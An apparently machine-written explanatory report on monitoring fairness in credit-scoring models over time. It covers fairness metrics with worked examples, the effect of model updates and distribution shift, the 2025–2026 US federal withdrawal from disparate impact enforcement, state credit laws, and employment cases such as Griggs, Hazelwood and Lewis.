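# Enforcing fairness requirements on changing models with periodic evidence

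## What a fairness test measures and what can change afterwards

Scoring models turn facts about a person into a number, which lenders, employers and public agencies use to decide whom to approve, interview or help. Anti-discrimination laws cover many of these decisions, so the organisations that use the models, and their regulators, test them for unequal outcomes between groups, such as Black and white loan applicants. Each test covers one version of a model and data from one limited period. The law applies all year, but the models and the people they score keep changing. Examiners, courts and compliance officers therefore have to judge how much a series of tests can establish about the time between them.

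Suppose a lender's model passes a fairness test in January. In March the lender retrains the model on newer loans, and by June it takes applications from a region it did not serve before. On its face, the January result shows an examiner in June only that an earlier model produced acceptable outcomes for a different set of people.

Upstart, a US platform, uses a machine-learning model to underwrite and price consumer loans for banks. Under a December 2020 agreement with two advocacy groups, the law firm Relman Colfax tested the model as an independent monitor. Its third public report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), identified an alternative model that would probably have served Upstart's purposes with a smaller disparity for Black applicants. Because Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, the monitor did not recommend the outdated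 alternative and instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to its current and future versions. When the monitorship closed, the findings in Relman Colfax's 2024 report of the same title still described a prior version of the model.

### From a score to a decision

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender picks a cutoff, approves applicants who score at or above it and refuses the rest. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), which simulates lending to 500,000 people with scores drawn from US credit data, writes this rule as 1{x ≥ θ}, which equals 1 (approve) when the score x is at least the cutoff θ and 0 (refuse) otherwise. Scores in the simulation run from 300 to 850, and each has a repayment rate taken from past borrowers. The scoring model determines each applicant's score, and the cutoff determines how much risk the lender accepts.

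Upstart's lending model predicts default and early repayment, combines the two into an expected cash flow, and converts the result into an interest rate and a decision. Upstart then applies its own overlays and adjustments, and partner banks add their own criteria. A change to any of these parts can alter who gets a loan, so "model update" here means any change to a model's weights, inputs, cutoff or surrounding rules that can alter decisions.

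### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, sex or age. A lender does this if it feeds that characteristic into a model, or uses a variable that predicts repayment only because it stands in for the characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule causes unjustified harm to a protected group, whatever the intent. The harm is unjustified if the rule meets no legitimate business need, or if another model or policy with a smaller disparity (a "less discriminatory alternative") would meet the same need.

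The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), issued by the five agencies that then regulated US banks and credit unions, give examples of open discrimination and disparate impact. A lender that offered credit card limits of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30, and $1,500 to older ones, discriminated openly by age. A lender that refused all home loans below $60,000 applied the same rule to everyone, but disproportionately excluded minority applicants because of their incomes or the house prices where they lived. The regulators added that a disparity alone does not prove a violation, since the lender may have a sound business reason for the rule. The federal credit regulation has since dropped disparate impact, with effect from 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by a consumer law centre, notes that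 a lawsuit against the change is pending and that the doctrine survives in housing law.

### Four measures and an example lender

Every measure below compares a protected group, which the law shields from discrimination in the comparison at hand, with a control group. Two of them need only approval rates:

Adverse impact ratio = protected group's approval rate ÷ control group's approval rate

Approval gap = control group's approval rate − protected group's approval rate

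Suppose a lender receives 4,000 applications from the control group and 600 from the protected group in one quarter. It approves 60% of the control group's applications and 50% of the protected group's. The adverse impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.60 = 0.833, and the approval gap is 10 percentage points.

Whether 0.833 counts as a pass depends on the threshold. The lender passes under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for hiring developed by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which sets the threshold at 0.80. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 for Upstart. Under that standard, the lender would have to look for a less discriminatory alternative, unless chance readily explained the difference. Only 12 fewer approvals in the protected group would put the lender exactly at 0.80, and only 24 more would put it at 0.90. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches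 to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises comparing a single number with a fixed threshold because estimates for small groups vary a great deal by chance.

The ratio and the gap can also lead to different conclusions. Approval rates of 90% and 80% have the same 10-point gap as rates of 20% and 10%, but the ratio is 0.889 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Neither measure adjusts for income, debts or credit history. Relman Colfax deliberately left out such adjustments at this stage, reasoning that even a legitimate criterion may have a less discriminatory substitute.

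The other two measures bring in repayment. P stands for the share of people in a group for whom something is true, and the bar means "among those who":

Gap among people who would repay = P(approved | would repay, control group) − P(approved | would repay, protected group)

Calibration by group: P(repays | score s, protected group) = P(repays | score s, control group), for every score s

A gap in approval rates among people who would repay means that good borrowers in one group are less likely to get a loan than good borrowers in the other. Calibration by group requires applicants with the same score to repay at the same rate in both groups. For example, if 90 in 100 control applicants with a score of 700 repay, then 90 in 100 protected applicants with that score should too. If the score is a probability of repayment, full calibration also requires it to match the actual repayment rate, so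 90% of applicants with a score of 0.9 should repay.

The table adds assumed repayment figures to the example lender's quarter.

| | Control group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 4,000 | 600 |
| Approved | 2,400 | 300 |
| Would repay (assumed) | 3,200 | 450 |
| Would repay and approved (assumed) | 2,160 | 270 |

On these figures the lender approves 67.5% of the control applicants who would repay and 60% of the protected applicants who would, a gap of 7.5 points. But 90% of approved borrowers repay in each group, so the lender's loan book would show no difference in repayment rates. Equal repayment among approved borrowers as a whole does not establish calibration, which has to hold at each score. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes three main families of fairness criteria in credit scoring. Independence covers the ratio and the approval gap,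 separation covers error rates such as the gap among people who would repay, and sufficiency covers calibration. A report that a model "passed" means little unless the reader knows which of these the tester used.

The other difficulty with repayment is getting the data. The lender in the table never learns that 1,220 of the people it refused would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Relman Colfax pointed out that Upstart's training data had the same gap, since they covered only loans that Upstart had approved and applicants had accepted. Repayment also takes time to observe, and the Upstart loans that the monitor studied ran for three or five years. A lender can calculate its ratio and approval gap as soon as the quarter closes, but it has to wait for the repayment measures and rely on estimates for refused applicants.

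### What can change after the test

The result of a fairness test at one point in time depends on the model, the cutoff, the applicants, and the relationship between applicants' features and repayment. Each of these can change independently.

The model changes when the lender retrains it, adds or removes inputs, or replaces it. Upstart staff routinely retrained the existing model on newer data, compared it with a candidate over at least 15 paired tests of accuracy, and generally adopted the candidate if it did significantly better. Such tests do not measure group disparities, which may rise or fall as accuracy improves. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, run the updated model and the frozen original on the same people, so that any difference in disparity comes from the update. This requires that someone kept the original and that the organisation knows about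 the update, which it may not if an outside company runs the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) advises customers who use a provider's language models to record which model version answered each request.

A lender can change its cutoff without changing the model. Lenders set cutoffs to suit their risk tolerance, market conditions or a supervisor's demands, and Upstart's partner banks applied different approval structures to one common model. If the example lender tightened its cutoff so that it approved 50% of control applicants and 39% of protected applicants, its ratio would drop from 0.833 to 0.78.

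A lender's applicants change when it advertises elsewhere or opens a new region or product, or when the economy shifts. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a credit model that passes at launch and then serves applicants from a different mix of regions. Overall accuracy, the figure on the business dashboard, holds steady while the approval gap widens past the level that would have blocked the launch. Lending decisions also change the later applicant pool. In the simulation in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, an accepted applicant's score changes by one amount after repayment and another after default, and a refused applicant's score also changes, so next year's scores partly depend on this year's cutoff.

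Finally, the link between features and repayment can shift. A steady job in a given industry may predict repayment well until that industry contracts. Such shifts can also change how two models compare. In an experiment, the monitor Relman Colfax trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's on held-out loans from the same years, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the first quarter of 2019. The experiment was imperfect because the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to drop from the alternative. Still, a lender that rejected the alternative because of the 8.9-point gap would have relied on a difference that had almost disappeared by the next quarter.

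Distribution shift includes changes in the applicants and changes in the link between their characteristics and repayment. A recession usually brings both at once. The resulting rise or fall in group disparities is called fairness drift, and its size depends on the measure. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if the proportions of good and bad borrowers within groups change, but good and bad borrowers in each group otherwise look the same as before, a fixed model keeps its approval rates among people who would repay, though its approval gap can still change. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), a credit model's approval gap by race ranged from about 1 to 3 points over the test years, and its gap among people who would repay ranged from about 1 to 8 points, under conditions that included a simulated recession.

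### Three claims that a test might support

People cite fairness tests to support claims that a model was fair on the test data, that it was fair throughout a period, or that it will stay fair.

The claim about the test data is the easiest to check, because anyone with the records of the 4,600 applications will calculate the same ratio of 0.833. The tester needs judgement to choose the measure and threshold. Generalising from these applicants to others like them also takes judgement, and requires a confidence interval.

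A claim about the whole period needs more evidence. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, treat a run of decisions as a sequence of coin tosses in which the coin may change at any time. An observer can compute the average of the recorded tosses but has to infer the bias of the current coin. For a lender, the average corresponds to approval rates over the year, and the current coin to the model, cutoff and applicants of a particular week. The two can differ widely. Suppose the example lender approves 60% of control applicants throughout the quarter, but approves 171 of the first 300 protected applicants and 126 of the remaining 300. The ratio for the quarter is 0.825, which is above four-fifths, although it was 0.95 in the first half and 0.70 in the second. Similarly, a lender could pass in January and December but fail in July. To rule that out, an examiner needs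 records from the months between, or good grounds for thinking that none of the four things changed in them.

The monitor found a favourable adverse impact ratio for Hispanic applicants to Upstart on data from the first quarter of 2021. Upstart's own figures for the first quarter of 2022 showed an adverse ratio, though it was still above the 0.90 mark. For Black applicants, the ratio was below 0.90 in both quarters and in the third quarter of 2021, the only quarter in between that the monitor examined. These three results make a persistent disparity quite likely, but they do not cover the other months.

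Cano and colleagues prove that no method can monitor the long-run average of the tosses if it assumes nothing about how the coins change. In their counterexample, one process always lands tails, and another lands tails until some step and heads from then on. The two records are identical before that step, so no analysis of the record can distinguish them. A forecast of fairness therefore needs an assumption from outside the test data, for instance that the lender will leave its model and cutoff alone until the next test. The lender can promise this, but not that the same sort of people will apply or that they will repay as earlier borrowers did.

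## Fairness requirements in force and who enforces them

In December 2026, the importance of the example lender's adverse impact ratio of 0.833 depends on the type of loan, the borrowers' state and who is asking. Federal examiners at national banks no longer ask for such figures, but a refused applicant can still use them in a federal lawsuit over a home loan. New York's financial regulator has warned lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may break state law, whether the loan is for a house or a car.

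The main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which bans discrimination in any part of a consumer or business credit transaction. It originally covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules under the statute, known as Regulation B. In 2011 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees consumer lending, took over most of the rule-writing.

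### Federal agencies drop disparate impact

From 1977 until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact liability under the name "effects test". In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to end this liability wherever possible and made enforcing it a low priority for agencies.

Bank regulators acted first. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop examining for disparate impact. Under the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025), a bulletin that also covers small community banks, examiners will not request, review or follow up on a bank's own analysis of its disparate impact risk. They will therefore not review a national bank's quarterly snapshots of approval ratios for disparate impact, whether the results are good or bad. Examiners still analyse the data that mortgage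 lenders report by law, but only for signs of disparate treatment.

In August 2025, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, also deleted disparate impact from its examination manual. The FDIC will assess possible discrimination "only through evidence of disparate treatment," according to the Oklahoma Bankers Association's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025).

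Neither change binds the Federal Reserve, which examines state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System. When the CFPB took over writing credit discrimination rules, the Federal Reserve Board kept that power for certain car dealers, and its version of Regulation B contained the same effects test language. A bank that the Federal Reserve examines should therefore ask its examiners which approach they follow rather than infer it from the OCC's bulletin.

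The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the credit statute against lenders that are not banks, such as finance companies and car dealers. In its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC announced that it would no longer pursue disparate impact in any context. It had already dropped the credit discrimination count from its case against Asbury Automotive, a group of car dealers, because it lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only with a disparate impact claim. The new policy also affected finished cases, and the FTC (2026) agreed to change the compliance obligations of two other dealer groups, Napleton and Passport, and of a person formerly associated with a third.

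### The new Regulation B and the argument over the statute

The CFPB proposed removing the effects test in November 2025, received about 64,500 public comments and adopted the rule as proposed in April 2026. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has stated that the effects test does not apply under the credit statute. The CFPB also changed its own comment on credit scoring systems, the part of the regulation that bore most directly on scoring models. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026) describes the old comment as noting that neutral factors in a scoring system could still be challenged under the effects test.

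The CFPB's case depends on the wording of the statute. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions, and not only to the actor's state of mind, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. The employment and housing statutes contain such language, including "otherwise adversely affect" and "otherwise make unavailable". The credit statute forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" based on a listed characteristic and has no comparable phrase. The CFPB added that the Federal Reserve Board had relied solely on congressional committee reports when it adopted the effects test in 1977. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the CFPB also raised the constitutional concern that the test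 may push lenders to balance their decisions by race.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for federal agencies, reached the same view in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) and added arguments from the statute's structure and history. The housing statute has exemptions that would serve no purpose unless disparate impact were illegal, whereas the credit statute's exemptions all make sense if it bans only intentional discrimination. When Congress amended the credit statute in 2010, no federal appeals court had squarely held that it covered disparate impact, so Congress had no settled reading to endorse. The office had advised the CFPB in 2018 that the effects test was a reasonable reading. At that time courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court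 ended that practice in 2024, and the office now asks only which reading is best.

NCLC replies that the agencies are discarding 50 years of consistent interpretation. The 1976 committee reports said courts should look at the effects of a lender's practices and cited *Griggs*, the Supreme Court's 1971 employment case on disparate impact, as a guide. Eight federal bodies accepted the effects test in a joint statement in 1994, and Congress later amended the statute without removing the test. NCLC also argues that "on the basis of" means the same in the credit statute as it did in *Griggs*.

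That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the employment provision in *Griggs* also contained the phrase "otherwise adversely affect". Section 805 of the housing statute, which covers home loans, supports the critics better. It forbids discrimination "against any person" because of a protected characteristic and has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under it in 2015. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the Court treated section 805 as an extension of section 804, which does have such a phrase, while the credit statute has none. The agencies have the better case on the credit statute's wording. Winnie Taylor, a legal scholar who supports disparate impact claims in credit, conceded in 2018 that the Court's 2015 test does not support those claims. The critics have the better case on the statute's history, but the Supreme Court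 now gives history less weight than text.

### The case for and against disparate impact in credit

Supporters of disparate impact analysis argue that intent is hard to prove and easy to hide. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the analysis "a critical tool to uncover hidden forms of discrimination" in 2020. He cited the spread of machine learning as a reason for the FTC to act against discriminatory algorithms. Odette Williamson of the National Consumer Law Center, quoted in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), said that credit discrimination still exists and can take "new and disguised" forms now that AI shapes financial products. The same press release cites 2023 mortgage data showing that lenders still refused applicants of colour more often than white applicants, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. Scoring models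 strengthen the argument because their developers may never have thought about race, so a law that covers only intentional discrimination can miss a disparity that an equally accurate model would have avoided.

Opponents of disparate-impact theory argue that it produces the discrimination it was meant to prevent. The FTC claims that a business can reliably protect itself only by balancing its outcomes by race, which is itself discriminatory. It also argues that an agency could pursue nearly anyone, because almost every policy affects groups differently. It quotes Justice Thomas's objection that the law should not presume an institution with a neutral practice "guilty of discrimination until proved innocent". The Office of Legal Counsel adds that businesses spend millions of dollars a year checking whether neutral conduct affects groups differently, and pass much of the cost on to customers.

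The executive order overstates what the old rule required when it describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Under the old Regulation B, a lender with a legitimate business need won unless a less harmful practice would have met that need as well. The objection about incentives is stronger. The example lender would commit disparate treatment if it used race to pick the 24 extra applicants it needs to reach a ratio of 0.90. Adopting a less discriminatory model is a much better option because it changes the rule for every applicant, although a critic could still object that group outcomes drove the choice.

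The FTC also criticises the measurements. Most lenders outside the mortgage market do not record applicants' race, so testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The FTC says this method has high error rates for racial minorities, and it lists the four-fifths rule among other suspect techniques. These criticisms matter even to supporters of disparate impact liability, because a lender may face the same objections in a state case.

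### Two lawsuits against the rule

On 27 May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, an umbrella group for fair housing organisations, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, joined by Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) accused the agency of reversing 50 years of fair lending protections. The Alliance's lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart's lending model. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The last brief is due on 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, expects the losing side to appeal and thinks the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts.

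The new Regulation B applies to lenders until a court rules otherwise. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under the credit statute, because it lets applicants sue and courts no longer have to defer to the CFPB's reading of it. If a court strikes the rule down in 2027, plaintiffs may also sue over loans made since July 2026. The statute protects a lender that followed an official rule in good faith, even if a court later invalidates the rule. A lender that stopped testing in July 2026 would probably rely on this defence, but it would not help against a claim under housing or state law.

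### Disparate treatment and proxies

The OCC, FDIC, CFPB and FTC still enforce the ban on disparate treatment. A lender can violate this ban without using race or sex as an input. Under the new comment in Regulation B, a neutral criterion is illegal if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. The Office of Legal Counsel gives the example of an employer who targets workers with a certain pension status because they are likely to be older.

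The intent requirement is hard to apply to machine-learned models. An algorithm may give weight to a variable that closely tracks race although nobody chose it for that reason, and under the CFPB's wording this alone is not a violation. A developer who keeps the variable because it tracks race has broken the law. If the developer knows about the link but keeps the variable because it predicts repayment, intent is much harder to prove, because the Supreme Court has held since 1979 that knowing about a disparity is different from intending it.

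An examiner looking for disparate treatment therefore needs records of who chose the inputs, what they knew and why they made each change. Snapshots can help the examiner decide where to look. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that disparities may sometimes suggest intentional discrimination, though they are never the violation itself. If the example lender's ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.70 in the week it introduced a new rule, the examiner would know which decision to ask about.

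### Home loans and hiring

The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact. As NCLC explains, the Act applies to loans for buying, improving or maintaining a home and to loans secured by one, such as home equity lines. It bars discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, family status and disability, but not age or income from public assistance. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation. Repeal would not change the Supreme Court's 2015 interpretation of the statute, so refused applicants could still sue for damages and court orders.

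The Supreme Court requires a Fair Housing Act plaintiff who relies on a statistical disparity to identify the policy that caused it. When a scoring model is involved, that policy might be the model itself, the cutoff score or an extra rule that a partner bank applied, so the plaintiff needs to know which of these were in force when the disparity arose.

Title VII, the federal employment statute, expressly provides for disparate impact claims against employers. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared in an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate impact guidelines, including those that contain the four-fifths rule, are unconstitutional. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate impact cases in court.

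### State law

Every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, and state courts do not have to follow the CFPB when they interpret these statutes. Disparate impact liability comes from a regulation in some states and from court decisions in others, and some statutes protect more groups than federal law does. NCLC identifies California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws, and counts seven credit discrimination statutes in California, six in Massachusetts and five in New York. A lender that operates nationally therefore cannot rely on a single state's rule.

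New York has taken the clearest position on disparate impact. Its statute covers the granting, withholding, renewal and terms of any form of credit. On the day the CFPB published its rule, the state's Department of Financial Services reminded the companies it regulates that a disparate impact may be unlawful. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that courts and agencies have also read Illinois law to allow disparate impact claims in credit, and it warns lenders in several states to keep monitoring. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026.

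California's legislature has tried to replace some of the lost federal supervision. Assembly Bill 801, described in July in *Asm. Mia Bonta’s AB 801 Targets Lending Bias* (Jack, 2026), would require fair lending reviews of state-chartered banks, credit unions and independent mortgage companies, and oblige them to serve the credit needs of all the communities where they do substantial business. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that by early September legislators had passed a bill to step up enforcement of discrimination law in lending and housing. The vote alone did not make the bill law, so a lender in California should confirm what the governor decided and check the final text before planning for new state examinations.

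An outcome statistic can prompt questions under any of these laws. The last column of the table shows whether that statistic alone can support a legal claim.

| Requirement | Who can enforce it in December 2026 | Decisions covered | Can outcome statistics alone start a case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit statute: no disparate treatment | CFPB, FTC, bank regulators, private plaintiffs | Any part of consumer or business credit | No. The case needs evidence of intent, including for proxies |
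| Credit statute: no disparate impact | Private plaintiffs, if a court rejects the CFPB's reading; the CFPB, OCC, FDIC and FTC have stopped | Any part of consumer or business credit | Not under the new Regulation B |
| Fair Housing Act: no disparate impact | Mainly private plaintiffs, since federal policy is against such claims | Loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, or secured on one | No. The plaintiff must also identify the policy that caused the disparity |
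| Title VII: no disparate impact | Mainly private plaintiffs, for the same reason | Hiring, promotion and other employment decisions | No. The plaintiff must also identify the employment practice responsible |
| New York credit law: no disparate impact | State agencies and state courts | Any form of credit | They can prompt a state inquiry, and the state does not have to prove intent |
| Other state credit and housing laws | State agencies and courts | Varies by statute | Depends on the state's regulations and court decisions |

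## How disparate impact law treats evidence from different dates

A home loan applicant who sues over a lender's scoring model has to prove the case in much the same way as a job applicant who sues over a hiring test. The Supreme Court developed the method of proof in employment cases from 1971 onwards, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. The Court drew on it in 2015, when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court's main rulings on which years' figures count, and on whether an employer can use an old study to defend a test it still uses, also come from the employment cases.

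### The three steps

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the employer required a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for any job outside its labour department. These rules excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones. The company had adopted them without studying whether they predicted good work, and employees who had never met them were doing their jobs well. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court held the rules unlawful anyway, because Congress had aimed Title VII at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives. The Court allowed employers to keep using tests that measure how well someone can do the particular job rather than ability in general.

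The Office of Legal Counsel describes how disparate impact is now proved in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), its June opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. The plaintiff first shows that the employer uses a particular practice that causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact. In a home loan case, the practice is a lending policy, and the lender has to explain what valid interest the policy serves.

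The statute states these requirements in the present tense. The employer "uses" a practice that "causes" a disparity, the practice "is" job related, and the employer "refuses" the alternative. The natural reading is that all of these must be true when the employer makes the decision the plaintiff challenges. A fairness test from January is therefore relevant to a decision in June only as evidence of what the model was doing in June.

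### Which years' figures count

In the 1972–73 school year, 1.4% of the teachers in the Hazelwood school district, near St Louis, were Black, and the next year 1.8% were. The federal government sued the district for intentional discrimination, and an appeals court ruled against the district after comparing those percentages with the share of Black teachers in the area. The Supreme Court sent the case back in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). Title VII had applied to public employers only since 24 March 1972, and the district had hired most of its staff before then. The Court said an employer that hired fairly from that day on would not violate Title VII even if it had previously kept an all-white workforce. It said the appeals court should have considered the teachers hired in the two school years after the law took effect. Of those 405 teachers, 15 (3.7%) were Black.

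Whether 3.7% was suspiciously low depended on the comparison. Black teachers made up 15.4% of the area's teachers if the area included the city of St Louis, which tried to keep its own teaching staff half Black, and 5.7% if it did not. The Court measured each gap in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical size of the variation that chance produces. If each of n hires has the same probability p of being a Black teacher, then:

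Expected number = n × p

Standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p))

For 405 hires and p = 0.154, the expected number is 62 and the standard deviation is 7.3, so the actual 15 is about 6.5 standard deviations below that. The Court said a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would undercut the assumption that the district hired without regard to race. The same formula gives the other figures in the table.

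| School year | Teachers hired | Black teachers hired | Expected at 5.7% | Shortfall in standard deviations | Expected at 15.4% | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | 282 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 | 43 | 5.5 |
| 1973–74 | 123 | 5 | 7 | 0.8 | 19 | 3.5 |
| Both years | 405 | 15 | 23 | 1.7 | 62 | 6.5 |

Justice Stevens, dissenting, argued that even the lower benchmark did not help the district. One of his law clerks had calculated that random hiring would produce so large a gap only about 5% of the time. Even if such a gap is weak evidence of discrimination, it does not show that hiring was fair. Justice Brennan, who joined the majority, agreed on this point. Likewise, a lender whose approval gap falls just short of two standard deviations cannot use that figure to rebut other evidence, even though the figure may not prove the plaintiff's case.

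The Supreme Court accepted in a footnote that discrimination before March 1972 may support an inference that it continued, particularly if the decision-making process had changed little. Justice Stevens thought this was true of Hazelwood, where principals chose teachers with almost no fixed criteria both before and after the law took effect. The case concerned intent, which past conduct can reveal and which a disparate impact plaintiff does not have to prove, but the point about continuity also applies to scoring models. A disparity measured in January is good evidence about June if the lender kept its model and cutoff and drew similar applicants, and much weaker evidence if it replaced the model in March.

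The comparison group has to fit the decisions too. In *Mandala v. NTT Data*, a 2020 appeal, the plaintiffs used national arrest and imprisonment figures to challenge a company's alleged refusal to hire people with certain criminal convictions. Judge Richard Sullivan objected that a racial disparity in the general population need not exist among qualified applicants for the jobs. The same objection would apply if a lender relied on figures from before it entered a new region, because applicants there may differ from those it tested.

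### The four-fifths rule and balanced totals

Many employers use the four-fifths rule, which is simpler than calculating standard deviations. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, two government departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted in 1978. The agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The Guidelines do not fix the period over which an employer should calculate the rates. If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the Guidelines allow evidence about the procedure's impact over a longer period, or about its impact when someone else used it in the same way in similar circumstances.

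*Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) illustrates the rule. A Connecticut state agency required candidates for supervisor posts to pass a written test in December 1978. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%), so the Black pass rate was 0.68 times the white rate. Four Black employees who failed the test sued in April 1979. More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the agency made its promotions. It took steps to include Black candidates and promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5%). The Black promotion rate was about 1.7 times the white rate.

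The agency argued that this balanced result, which lawyers call the "bottom line", defeated the claim. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding five to four that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, so an employer cannot justify a discriminatory barrier to one person by treating other members of the same group well. Justice Powell, writing for the dissenters, argued that the plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone had treated them differently because of race and relied entirely on group figures, so the employer should be able to reply with group figures of its own.

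*Teal* concerned two stages of one selection process, and the Court did not consider averages over time, but its reasoning applies readily to them. The example lender's ratio was 0.95 in the first half of the quarter and 0.70 in the second, for an acceptable 0.825 overall. On the majority's view, the lender cannot defend refusing an applicant in the second half by pointing to the people it approved in the first. Justice Powell's objection is harder to dismiss here than it was in *Teal*. A plaintiff free to choose any dates can find two weeks with a low ratio in most records, so a court should ask why the plaintiff's period begins and ends where it does. A period that starts with a model update has an obvious justification.

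The agencies that wrote the Guidelines had said they would usually take no action over one part of a selection process if the whole process showed no adverse impact. They described this as enforcement discretion, and a person excluded by that part could still sue. So even if an employer's annual total satisfies an agency, an individual could still challenge the results of one stage or, by extension, one month.

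### A new claim with each use

The Supreme Court decided in *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2010) whether an employer can violate Title VII by applying an old decision. More than 26,000 people took a test for firefighter jobs in July 1995. In January 1996 the city announced that it would draw candidates at random from those who scored at least 89 out of 100. It told applicants who scored from 65 to 88 that they had passed but were unlikely to be called. The city picked its first group in May 1996, its second in October, and nine more over the next six years. It conceded that the cutoff had a "severe disparate impact" on Black applicants.

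A Title VII plaintiff in Chicago had 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC. The first Black applicant to file did so on 31 March 1997, more than 400 days after the announcement and 319 days after the first selection. The appeals court dismissed the case as too late, reasoning that the only discriminatory act was the decision to sort the scores and that everything afterwards was an "automatic consequence". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the city "used" the practice of excluding people who scored below 89 each time it filled a new class. Every use after the first fell within the deadline. Nobody had filed in time to challenge the adoption of the cutoff, but that did not make the later uses lawful.

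The result would have been different for a disparate treatment claim. A plaintiff who alleges intent has to show deliberate discrimination within the filing period, so an intentional choice made years earlier may be too old to challenge even if it still affects applicants. For a disparate impact claim about a scoring model, the relevant date is when the model made or shaped the decision. If an employer chose its model in 2023 and still uses it unchanged in 2026, the relevant date for an applicant scored in 2026 is in 2026.

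### Causation when the applicants change

A plaintiff must also show that the practice caused the disparity. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court called this a "robust causality requirement", so plaintiffs need to show more than an imbalance between groups (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In employment cases, the Office of Legal Counsel would go further and require proof, from the first pleading onwards, that the practice rather than "external factors" produced the disparity.

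Distribution shift makes this requirement difficult to apply. Suppose a lender keeps the same model and cutoff, a factory in one town closes, and the adverse impact ratio falls from 0.833 to 0.78 because the protected applicants now have lower incomes. The lender would say that the closure caused the change, and the best reply comes from *Griggs*. The Supreme Court attributed Black applicants' lower test results to inferior schooling in segregated schools, which the company did not run, but still held the employer responsible for using a test that excluded them without a job-related reason. On that reasoning, the model causes the disparity among the people it scores, whatever made those people different. The Office of Legal Counsel's wording supports the lender, but a court that adopted it in full would have trouble explaining the result in *Griggs*.

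An examiner can still separate the two parts of the disparity by running the old and new applicants through the same model. If the ratio differs, the change came from the applicants. The lender must still justify the model, but this finding may affect what the lender could reasonably have done and when it should have noticed.

### How old a justification can be

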